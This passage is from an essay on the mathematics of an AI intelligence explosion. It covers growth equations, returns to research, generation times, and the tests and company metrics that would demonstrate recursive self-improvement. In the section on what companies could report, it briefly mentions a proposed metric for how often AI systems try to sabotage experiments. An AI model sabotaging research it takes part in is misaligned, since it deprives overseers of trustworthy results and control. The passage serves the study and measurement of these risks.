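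The researchers' record on more concrete questions is mixed at best. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. These errors give reason to distrust confident predictions that AI progress will be slow. They are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because people can underestimate how much progress money and computing power will bring and still be right that each further improvement gets harder.

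## Mathematical models of self-improvement

Each improvement to AI may make the next one harder to find, but it also makes the AI systems searching for it more productive. Since the 1980s, computer scientists and economists have written equations to work out which effect is stronger. The equations identify the quantities that matter and show that a small difference in one of them can determine whether progress slows down or speeds up, but they can't establish whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

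### The growth equation

Let A be the capability of AI systems, expressed as a single number, and let dA/dt be the rate at which A grows. The simplest way to describe feedback is to make this rate depend on the level that A has already reached:

dA/dt = k × A^m

The constant k sets the overall speed, and the growth exponent m sets the strength of the feedback. If m is 0, capability has no effect on progress, so A rises by the same amount every year. If m is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If m is 2, doubling A quadruples the yearly gain.

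The percentage growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, or k × A^(m−1). It rises with A if m is above 1 and falls if m is below 1. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the one before:

| m | Successive doubling times in years, if the first takes one year | Time for ten doublings | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 4, 8 … | 1,023 years | Linear |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 … | 75 years | Quadratic |
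| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 10 years | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 … | 3.3 years | Hyperbolic |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 … | 2.0 years | Hyperbolic |

In the last two rows, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 3.4 years and 2 years, respectively. The solution to the equation becomes infinite at the end of that time, which is a mathematical singularity. The population curve that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted in 1960 is a hyperbola of this kind, with m close to 2.

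Any exponent m above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, set k and the starting level to 1 and solved the equation for exponents close to 1. The level reaches infinity at time 10 with an exponent of 1.1, and at time 100 with an exponent of 1.01. The singularity moves further into the future as m approaches 1, but it disappears only when m is exactly 1. Kurzweil gives the same rule in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*.

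### How research produces ideas

The growth equation doesn't explain where m comes from. In 1995 Charles Jones, later one of the economists who measured falling research productivity, proposed a formula for the output of research. It is known as an idea production function:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their combined output by only about 1.5. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts A's percentage growth rate by about 29 per cent when the number of researchers stays the same.

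With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, percentage growth in technology falls towards zero. It stays constant only if the number of researchers keeps rising fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so that λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Technology then doubles λ/β times each time research effort doubles. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that research effort in the economy as a whole grows by 4 per cent a year and technology by 1.25 per cent, which makes r about 0.3.

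Jones attributed the rising number of researchers to population growth, which technology had made possible, as in Kremer's historical model.

### Replacing researchers with AI

Recent models use Jones's formula but let AI systems do the research. A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, and C for the computing power available to run AI researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them:

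L = C × A

Putting this into the idea production function gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the growth equation again, with m = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if m is above 1, which means that λ must be larger than β and r must be above 1. The two quantities pass 1 together, but otherwise have different values:

m = 1 + λ × (1 − 1/r)

The table shows three hypothetical cases with λ = 0.6 and fixed computing power. "Pace" means the percentage growth rate of efficiency. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

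| r | β | m | Pace after ten doublings, compared with the start | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.35 times | 16.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 2 times | 7.5 years |
| 1.9 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 7 times | 4.8 years |

Progress accelerates only slowly when r is just above 1. With r at 1.2 and λ at 0.6, the pace doubles over a thousandfold gain in efficiency, and those ten doublings take three-quarters of the time they would take at a constant pace. If λ were 0.3, the pace would increase by a factor of only 1.4 over the same gain.

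Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different quantities. In Ord's paper, r is the growth exponent, called m here, while in others it is λ/β. Confusing them causes large errors. If λ/β is 1.9, the pace increases sevenfold after ten doublings, but someone who mistook 1.9 for the growth exponent would expect a 512-fold increase.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold by adding up feedback loops. They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent, and multiply these elasticities to get the strength of the loop. In the model above, better software affects the search for further improvements directly, with strength 1 − β, and by providing more AI labour, with strength λ. Progress accelerates by itself if the two strengths add up to more than 1, which is equivalent to m being above 1.

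This threshold applies only to fixed computing power. A loop too weak to accelerate by itself can still multiply the effect of buying more chips. Suppose r is 0.8 and computing power doubles every year. Efficiency would eventually settle at four doublings a year, because AI labour would then double five times a year and each doubling would produce 0.8 doublings of efficiency. Progress would slow once computing power stopped growing.

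### Two early models

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) combined AI labour with progress in computer hardware. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that AI systems would eventually match the whole human community of computer scientists. He reasoned that twice as many researchers would halve the cost in two years instead of four.

Two equations describe what would happen next. The research community grows at a rate equal to yearly spending on AI times the computing power that each dollar buys. Computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the community's size. Each therefore speeds up the other, and with any positive level of spending the community becomes infinite in a finite time. If a year's spending at the starting price buys AI systems equal to the entire human community, this takes less than five years.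 With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes more than 21.

Ord gives a simpler version in which AI does all the work. As in Yudkowsky's 1996 sketch, successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so together they never take more than four years.

These results depend on the assumption that ideas never get harder to find. In Jones's notation, Solomonoff set λ to 1 and β to 0 for hardware research, but Bloom and colleagues' findings on Moore's law imply that β for chips was well above zero. Solomonoff himself cautioned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid, and he predicted only that the artificial research community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

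He did question whether doubling the number of researchers gives less than twice the output. In an afterthought to the essay, he argued that a single large machine would share all its knowledge internally, while human scientists must communicate through speech and writing. A machine with ten times the capacity might therefore produce much more than ten times the science. This would put λ above 1, whereas in Jones's formula it is normally 1 or less. Estimates of λ from human research teams may therefore be a poor guide to AI, although large groups of AI agents could also duplicate one another's work.

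*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) separates the growth of knowledge from its effect on computers. It assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, as when one discovery halves the calculation a task needs and another doubles the number of circuits on a chip. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, the result is a singularity. If both contribute, with people working steadily and computers gradually overtaking them, progress looks ordinary for a long time before it accelerates sharply.

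Moravec called the first assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect. He then tried weaker assumptions. If computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, as Kurzweil assumed, growth is only exponential. If it grows with the square of knowledge, the model again produces a singularity. Computing power could grow this way if both the power of each computer and the number of computers rose in proportion to knowledge.

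Hal Finney objected to models of this kind in a 1999 email discussion, *Re: Hans Moravec*. He expected diminishing returns, along with losses from coordinating more and more computers and people. Another participant complained that such exercises were reinventing fifty years of economic research on growth. Jones's formula partly addresses both objections, because β and λ represent the two effects Finney described. But the formula doesn't show that either effect is strong enough to prevent acceleration.

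### Faster than exponential without infinity

In the growth equation, any growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice to raise A to a power, and that it is not true of feedback in general. He replaces A^m with an unspecified function f:

dA/dt = f(A)

Growth is faster than exponential if f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, rises without limit as A grows. A singularity requires more than that. When A grows at rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

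time to infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A)

If this total is finite and f(A) stays positive, A reaches infinity on a definite date. If the total is infinite, A keeps growing forever but remains finite at every date.

Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose that the first doubling takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Growth is faster than exponential because the doublings keep getting shorter. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … increases without bound, so there is no date by which all the doublings have happened. The first thousand take about seven and a half years and the first million a little over 14.

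The equation dA/dt = A × log A produces roughly this pattern, and Moravec had found the same kind of growth with a slightly different formula. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 produces a singularity again. Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity, but only within a narrow range.

Ord thinks this zone is more plausible than it looks. A could be the number of AI researchers, each of whom benefits slightly from the others' work, so that one researcher's output rises with the logarithm of A. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a related formula, in which the growth rate of technology depends on the logarithm of research effort and ideas don't get harder to find. If research effort were proportional to the level of technology, this would give the same equation. However, if ideas got even slightly harder to find, growth would fall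 below this zone.

The distinction also affects what counts as an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capability reaching infinity in finite time, while the wider definition used here also includes growth that keeps accelerating without a singularity.

### The time round the loop

The equations so far also assume that an improvement helps research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train, test and deploy a system before it can contribute to the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) starts with separate update cycles, then removes this delay by shrinking the time between them to zero, which gives its continuous equation.

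Ord argues that earlier models neglected the generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. Suppose that A starts at 1 and that dA/dt = A², with time measured in years. A then reaches infinity after one year. If improvements instead arrive once a year and each adds A² to A, then A is 2 after one year, and in the following years it is 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. This growth is extremely fast, but a fixed generation time makes a singularity impossible, because only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

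A singularity therefore requires the generation time to fall towards zero quickly enough for the times to add up to a finite total, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. If successive trips take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one year, but if they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit. A singularity occurs if and only if the Zeno condition holds and A eventually passes every level.

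The second condition is easy to meet, since adding the same fixed amount on each trip is enough. But large gains cannot make up for trips that shorten too slowly. If successive trips take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on units of time, there is no singularity even if each trip multiplies A by a huge number.

Generation time, the time one loop of self-improvement takes, is easy to confuse with doubling time. A loop that takes one month and doubles capability has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two months and quadruples it. If the gain per loop keeps growing, doubling time can fall towards zero without a singularity, because each loop still takes a month. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

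Developers already have improvement loops of very different lengths. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, designing a better pre-training process takes months, and an AI agent can rewrite the software that surrounds a model in seconds. But the shortest loops affect only a small part of an AI system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the rest of the system also improves.

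Delay matters even if we set aside whether growth becomes infinite. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses three quantities to describe feedback at a given moment: the share of a capability gain that turns into more productive research, the rate at which further improvement gets harder, and the delay before the gain feeds back into research. That share can be small if most of a model's extra ability is lost during testing and deployment. A long delay can also make a strong feedback loop look weak for months.

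### Phases and plateaus

Some limit would stop a real explosion before it reached infinity. Ord considers a minimum generation time one of the most likely limits, because training runs, experiments and chip production all take time however good the researchers are.

Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. With no minimum time per generation, capability would reach infinity after 48 months. If no generation can take less than a month, capability after 48 months is 4,096 times its starting level. Growth from then on is exponential, with capability doubling every month, compared with 12 months for the first doubling.

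The trajectory Ord considers most plausible follows the same course. At first, human researchers drive exponential progress. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, provided that each generation still improves capability by the same percentage. Finally, growth levels off as capability approaches a ceiling.

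A common equation for this last phase is:

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

While A is far below the ceiling K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As A gets close to K, the term approaches zero and growth stops. Early data can't show where the ceiling is, because when A is 1 per cent of K, growth is only 1 per cent slower than it would be without a ceiling.

One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning the failures and breakdowns that interrupt any real process. Mathematically, the resistance has to grow fast enough to prevent the singularity. If growth is proportional to A² and resistance only to A, a system that starts above the point where the two balance still reaches infinity. Frictions that stay small compared with the gains would delay an explosion but not prevent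 it.

How far intelligence can grow before it reaches a limit matters more than whether a limit exists. Ord lists possible limits ranging from those of intelligence itself and the energy available in the solar system down to those of silicon chips, neural networks and training data. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* includes a physical limit on the rate of research, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Such a limit might allow growth by many orders of magnitude, but neural networks or training data might impose a much lower one. Ord warns against assuming that every intelligence explosion would end at the same level.

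Jones's formula has no upper limit. Ideas get steadily harder to find, but growth never stops completely. This follows from the choice of equation, so a good fit to past research data is not evidence that no limit exists.

### Two warnings about measurement

Ord first warns that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The date of a singularity depends on f(A) at every level of A, including levels that nobody has reached. Weak returns in one range can be followed by strong returns in the next, or the reverse.

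A rising growth rate implies a coming singularity in the simple growth equation, but not in every model. Suppose that capability, A, grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, A would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. Capability would be more than a thousand times its starting level after a year, but it would still be finite at every later date.

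Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which a real acceleration could end as a temporary "growth spurt". The first is that AI might speed up only part of the work. Suppose a training process has two necessary stages, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient makes the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient, and no further improvement to that stage can make the whole process more than twice as efficient. The second is that one kind of improvement may have a low limit. If low-level software already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can improve at most twofold. In both cases, feedback measured early in the spurt would look stronger than it later turned out to be.

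Measurements of returns are still useful. Ord treats values of m above 1 as evidence for an explosion and values below 1 as evidence against, but also wants to know whether m is changing and how far generation times can fall. Measurements near the threshold would have to be very precise, and existing measures of AI capability are rough. With λ at 0.6, for example, increasing r from 0.8 to 1.2 only increases m from 0.85 to 1.1.

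The second warning is that some measures can go to infinity while general ability does not. One is the average number of tasks a system completes between failures. At 99 per cent reliability, a system fails once in 100 tasks, and at 99.9 per cent, once in 1,000. At 100 per cent, the average is infinite, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where early equations gave an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

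METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. It could become infinite if a system completed every kind of task in the test perfectly reliably at any length. The same system might still learn slowly from new experience, lack creativity or fail at harder kinds of work. A rapidly rising time horizon is evidence of growing reliability on long tasks, but not necessarily of a singularity in general ability.

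The choice between a measure and its logarithm matters less here than for Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Switching to the logarithm cannot remove a singularity, because if a measure rises without limit before a certain date, its logarithm does too. A different measure can remove one only if it stays below some maximum while the first measure goes to infinity.

Software efficiency, the quantity in most recent models, might also improve faster than general ability. Unlimited efficiency would let an AI system make any number of attempts at a problem, but this helps much less without a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value across the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could rapidly become better at improving its own training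 software while its ability to run a business or do laboratory science improved much more slowly.

### What the models assume

The basic model treats AI and human researchers as interchangeable, so research output depends only on the total amount of labour. It also keeps λ and β constant far beyond the range researchers have observed. The number of human researchers has never increased a thousandfold within a few years, so there is no direct evidence about how much their work would overlap if it did.

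The assumption that labour is the only input may be the most important one. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better software doesn't necessarily provide more of it. Suppose that research effort is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing power for experiments, and that this computing power is fixed. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the exponent on AI labour falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The growth exponent then falls from 1.1 to 0.8, and after ten doublings the pace is a quarter of its starting level instead of double. The reduction would be smaller if more efficient software also made experiments need less computing power.

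The basic model also omits factors that could speed up self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues add economic feedback, in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for chips and data. This feedback could produce acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone, although they expect it to work more slowly than the software loop. Ord treats the basic model as something of a lower bound because it also leaves out gains in intelligence itself.

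Progress could also become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the growth curve. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress in AI as a decade would have otherwise. Ord points out that this would create many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, including less time for safety research and for society to respond.

Technology could advance quickly even if returns to research were far below the threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that r is about 0.3 and that research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after AI's contribution to research matches that of humans. It calculates that technology would end up about 50 times as advanced as at the start, which would take more than 300 years at the normal rate. The calculation assumes the growth in AI labour instead of deriving it from feedback. More chips and better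 software would have to supply the whole increase, which is nearly ten-millionfold over the decade.

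## What a demonstration of recursive self-improvement must show

Equations describe what an accelerating loop would look like, but not whether one exists. When an AI company announces that its latest model helped to build a better one, this could be the start of an intelligence explosion or ordinary progress with a new tool. To tell the difference, a demonstration of recursive self-improvement has to meet five conditions:

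1. **Causation.** The AI system caused the gain, and not extra computing power, staff or data.
2. **Transfer.** The gain makes the system better at improving AI, and not only at a benchmark.
3. **Repetition.** The improved system makes a further improvement, and this continues over several generations.
4. **Sustained returns.** With computing power fixed, later gains don't shrink too fast.
5. **Coverage.** The loop includes the steps that limit progress, such as choosing research directions, running experiments and training models.

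A loop that meets the first three conditions is recursive self-improvement as defined earlier. The last two conditions help determine whether the loop could grow into an intelligence explosion.

### Causation

AI companies usually change several things at once. Suppose a company triples its computing power, doubles its staff and gives everyone a new AI agent, and its models then improve one and a half times as fast as before. The agent may have caused all, some or none of the speedup. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power.

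A company that only bought more chips could seem to have found better algorithms, even if researchers measure efficiency instead of raw performance. Researchers usually credit better algorithms with any improvement that extra computing power doesn't explain, but some algorithms save more computing power at larger scales. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at one training budget and 26 times as efficient at a budget 30 times larger.

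Ideas also move between organisations. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that language models rely on residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research. If academics or competitors supplied the ideas behind a company's progress, a count of the company's own staff and AI agents would leave out their contribution.

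The best evidence that an AI system sped up progress would be that similar teams with the same chips and data made more progress with it than without it. If teams using the system were ahead only when they had more resources, the system was probably not the cause.

### Transfer

A model that scores higher in mathematics is not necessarily a better AI researcher. Even tests of research skill can mislead. Chan and colleagues note that these tests leave out the unclear goals, long projects and coordination of real research, and that answers may have leaked into a model's training data. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that improving one component of a system does not necessarily improve its general research ability.

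*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a failure of transfer called "scientific amnesia". A model's behaviour improves over repeated rounds of training, but knowledge of how to do the research doesn't build up, so each round is no easier than the last.

To test for transfer, researchers could give the old and new systems the same unfamiliar problem in AI development, with equal time and computing power. A larger improvement from the new system would be evidence of transfer, while better results only on tasks like those in its training would be evidence against it.

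### Repetition and sustained returns

Two hypothetical loops show why one improvement is not enough. Loop A gains 50 per cent in its first generation, and each later gain is half the one before. Loop B gains 20 per cent in every generation.

| Generation | Gain in Loop A | Level of Loop A | Gain in Loop B | Level of Loop B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 20% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.88 | 20% | 1.44 |
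| 3 | 12.5% | 2.11 | 20% | 1.73 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 2.24 | 20% | 2.07 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 2.31 | 20% | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.38 | 20% | 6.19 |

Loop B overtakes Loop A in the fifth generation, and Loop A never passes about 2.4 times its starting level. A large first gain is therefore weak evidence of how much a loop will improve later. It may only mean that the system was the first to work seriously on neglected software. The second generation isn't much more informative, because gains of 25 and 20 per cent are hard to tell apart with rough measurements.

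Loop B isn't an intelligence explosion either, at least not yet. Its growth is exponential if every generation takes the same time and improves by the same percentage. The growth rate rises only if the generations get shorter or the percentage gains get larger, so researchers need to report both how long each generation took and how much it gained.

Whether gains shrink "too fast" also depends on time. Suppose the first gain is 20 per cent, each later gain is a tenth smaller than the last, and each generation takes a fifth less time than the one before. Progress accelerates because the time falls faster than the gains, but the system never passes about 6.7 times its starting level. An observer who saw only the acceleration could easily expect the system to improve far more than that.

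An unbroken chain in which each new system finds the next improvement would be evidence of repetition. The case would be much weaker if human developers had to supply a new idea whenever the chain stalled. Gains that hold up over many generations on the same computing budget would be evidence of sustained returns, but only for the levels of capability the chain had reached. If the gains held up only because the budget kept growing, that would be evidence against sustained returns.

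### Coverage

AI systems have made the most visible progress in writing code. Chan and colleagues explain that large training runs are harder to hand over to AI because the people in charge rely on rules of thumb and intervene when something goes wrong.

Statistics on automation can be misleading when one slow step still needs people. Suppose AI does 19 of 20 research steps and people do the slowest one. The work is 95 per cent automated by number of steps, but progress may be hardly any faster. Automating the last step would add only five percentage points, but it might speed up research enormously.

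That last step may well be choosing what to work on. Chen and colleagues distinguish judging whether a result is an improvement from deciding which questions deserve attention. They find that self-improvement works best where the judging is reliable, as with computer-checked proofs, but such checks don't help choose the question.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The scientists graded the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering but failed at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and abandoning approaches that weren't working. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better in Jaffe and Sherburn's October comparison with human experts. But people chose the questions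 in both tests, so neither shows whether AI can choose a research direction.

The clearest sign that the loop covers every step of AI development would be a shorter time from the first idea to a finished successor. If AI wrote more and more of the code but the cycle took as long as before, the loop would still be missing the step that limits the speed of development.

### What counts as the self

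Salvaggio objects mainly to the word "self". Chen and colleagues describe every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". Salvaggio adds that something has to generate the signal that tells a system what counts as better, and something has to change that signal when necessary. Salvaggio argues that current models can't do this equally well at every level of their own design. If people still choose the goals and write the tests, it is misleading to say the AI is improving itself.

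Other writers define recursive self-improvement differently. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AIs replace human researchers and build other, better AI systems, from a "hard" version, in which an AI redesigns itself but keeps its memories and goals. Another post, *Recursive self improvement is three different things*, describes better software around an unchanged model as an improvement "of systems, not of minds", but warns that it could still do great harm.

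Salvaggio's objection is strong against the claim that an AI is building itself, but much weaker against the claim that AI progress speeds up further AI progress, since that feedback loop can include a whole company. But if the company is the "self", new staff are an outside input, just as new chips are, so a demonstration would have to keep the number of staff fixed or subtract the effect of hiring. Anyone claiming to have observed recursive self-improvement should therefore state in advance which people, machines and data belong to the system, and record everything that comes in from outside.

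What the people do also matters. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews each change, those in which an automatic signal guides the changes but people check the results and control deployment, and those with no human review. Nearly all the research they surveyed falls in the second group.

Salvaggio also compares a sealed loop to a microphone placed too close to its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it is only noise. This is a fair warning about model collapse, but AI research is less closed because experiments can produce results the model didn't predict. Salvaggio's related point about diversity is harder to dismiss, since a thousand copies of one model may all try similar ideas. That would lower λ, the exponent for how much additional researchers contribute.

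### A reproduction number for AI research

Mikhail Burtsev, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, allows people to be part of the system and asks whether its gains reproduce. In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people whom each infected person infects, and an outbreak grows if it is above 1. Burtsev defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

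In the formula R = aχ/σ, a is how strongly a small gain in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 0.75 and the effect of each gain fades from one development cycle to the next. If the company tested and adopted the AI's ideas more efficiently, raising χ to 0.8, R would be 1.2 and the effects would grow, even though the AI was no more capable.

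Burtsev measures research ability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, at constant prices. The scale is logarithmic, so each halving of the cost counts as the same amount of progress. If outside research effort is constant and the delay is short, R passes 1 when the percentage growth rate begins to rise, which is also when the growth exponent m passes 1.

The speed of progress is a poor guide to R. In Burtsev's basic model, more money or staff makes progress faster but leaves R unchanged. A system with R just above 1 may at first look the same as one making ordinary progress. Feedback can also matter a great deal when R stays below 1. In one such illustrative scenario, superintelligence arrives after about 74 years instead of 96.

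In the same model, measuring one company may not be enough. Suppose the reproduction number within each of two similar companies is 0.7, and each gets a further 0.4 from the other's advances. The reproduction number for the pair is then 1.1, so gains grow as they pass back and forth, although neither company could sustain this growth alone.

The main weakness is that nobody has measured a, χ and σ separately. Burtsev chose the values in the scenarios to illustrate different outcomes, so the dates are not forecasts.

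### What AI companies could report

Some of the missing evidence is already in company records. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. Eight of them bear most directly on the five conditions:

| Metric | Condition | Ease of collection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Transfer | High | Tests are simpler than real research |
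| Humans, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Causation, coverage | Moderate | Results depend on the skill of the people tested |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Sustained returns | Moderate to high | It doesn't show what caused a saving |
| Staff estimates of their productivity gains | Causation | High | People may misjudge the benefit |
| AI's part in major decisions | Coverage | Low to moderate | Staff may understate it |
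| How researchers spend their time | Coverage | Moderate | It misses mental effort |
| How computing power is divided between activities | Coverage | Moderate to high | Market demand also changes it |
| Computing's share of research spending | Coverage | High | Larger training runs or chip prices also change it |

None of these metrics tracks whether a gain in one generation of models leads to another gain in the next, so showing that improvement repeats requires separate evidence. Most of the other six concern human oversight. One, for example, measures how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics show automation only after it has happened, and that companies might understate it to avoid regulation. They suggest that companies report confidentially to governments and that outside organisations check the results.

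Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation and ask what data they would need to estimate its terms. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is above 1: the returns to research effort (r), how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. They consider the second quantity the hardest to measure.

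An estimate of r is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. The growth of research effort is the average growth of staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers, weighted by each input's share of spending. Suppose these shares are 40, 50 and 10 per cent, and the inputs grow by 4, 8 and 30 per cent in a month. Research effort then grows by 8.6 per cent. If software efficiency grows by 4.3 per cent that month, r is 0.5. The weights are reliable only if an extra dollar adds about the same amount of research whichever input the company spends it on.

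The economists found no public data on how much companies spend running AI systems for research. They ask companies to publish this figure, along with spending on experiments, the computing power used to train models since 2024, separate counts of researchers and engineers, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. In a July 2026 note, METR said that companies had released a lot of useful data over the previous six months but could share much more.

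Even with better data, it would be unclear how to respond to a worrying result. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now report several measures of this kind, including staff productivity, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits on automation. Chen and colleagues found almost no research on how outsiders could verify what a training loop is or isn't improving.

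### Experiments that could settle the matter

A company could test how much AI helps its research by allowing AI assistance on a randomly chosen half of a group of similar projects. It would compare how much each project improved training efficiency, since hours saved or lines of code might not lead to better models. Random assignment would prevent the most capable teams from choosing the AI and making it look more effective than it is. But the comparison would probably understate AI's effect, because teams without AI would still use ideas and software from teams that had it.

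A second version would give half the projects the newest model and the other half its predecessor. This comes closer to measuring the effect of a further gain in capability, which the economists need. An AI assistant could be very useful compared with none even if its latest upgrade added little.

Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers random computing budgets to see how much their output depends on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour, perhaps using AI workers instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If they expected 10 per cent more progress from doubling researchers, 20 per cent from doubling computing power and 90 per cent from doubling both, their answers would imply that adding AI researchers without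 more chips would achieve little. But these would be opinions about a situation the managers had never faced.

In the experiment proposed earlier, each model improves a training procedure, which then produces the next model. This would test transfer, repetition and sustained returns together. The experiment needs a control group to separate the effect of models getting better at research from the effect of problems getting harder. Each new model would take over the research in one branch, while the original model would continue it in the other, starting from the improvements already found. Both branches would get the same chips, data and time in every round.

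Suppose the second improvement is 20 per cent smaller than the first when the original model does the research, but only 10 per cent smaller when its successor does. The 20 per cent drop shows how much harder the problem has become. The successor's extra ability makes up for about half of that drop, so Burtsev's R is roughly 0.5. R would be above 1 only if the successor's improvement were larger than the first one. Researchers would have to repeat both branches several times, because a lucky discovery could change the result.

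Such an experiment is affordable with small models, but the results might not apply to the largest ones. Ho and Whitfill propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford that test at the largest scale.

To test for recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense, a company could set the goal, budget and stopping time in advance, then let the AI choose the experiments, run them and train the next model without human help. The company would have to publish every run, because if staff started 50 runs and reported only the best, people would still have selected the result.

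The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom Cunningham quotes in his survey of definitions, describes three levels of success. At "adequacy", AI systems can barely keep producing something after the people leave. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing the people. At "supremacy", the work would go faster without the people. A company could test for all three by running the same research programme with people alone, AI alone and both together.

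A successful run without people would be strong evidence of coverage, but full autonomy would not by itself show that progress was accelerating.

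## Experiments on systems that improve themselves

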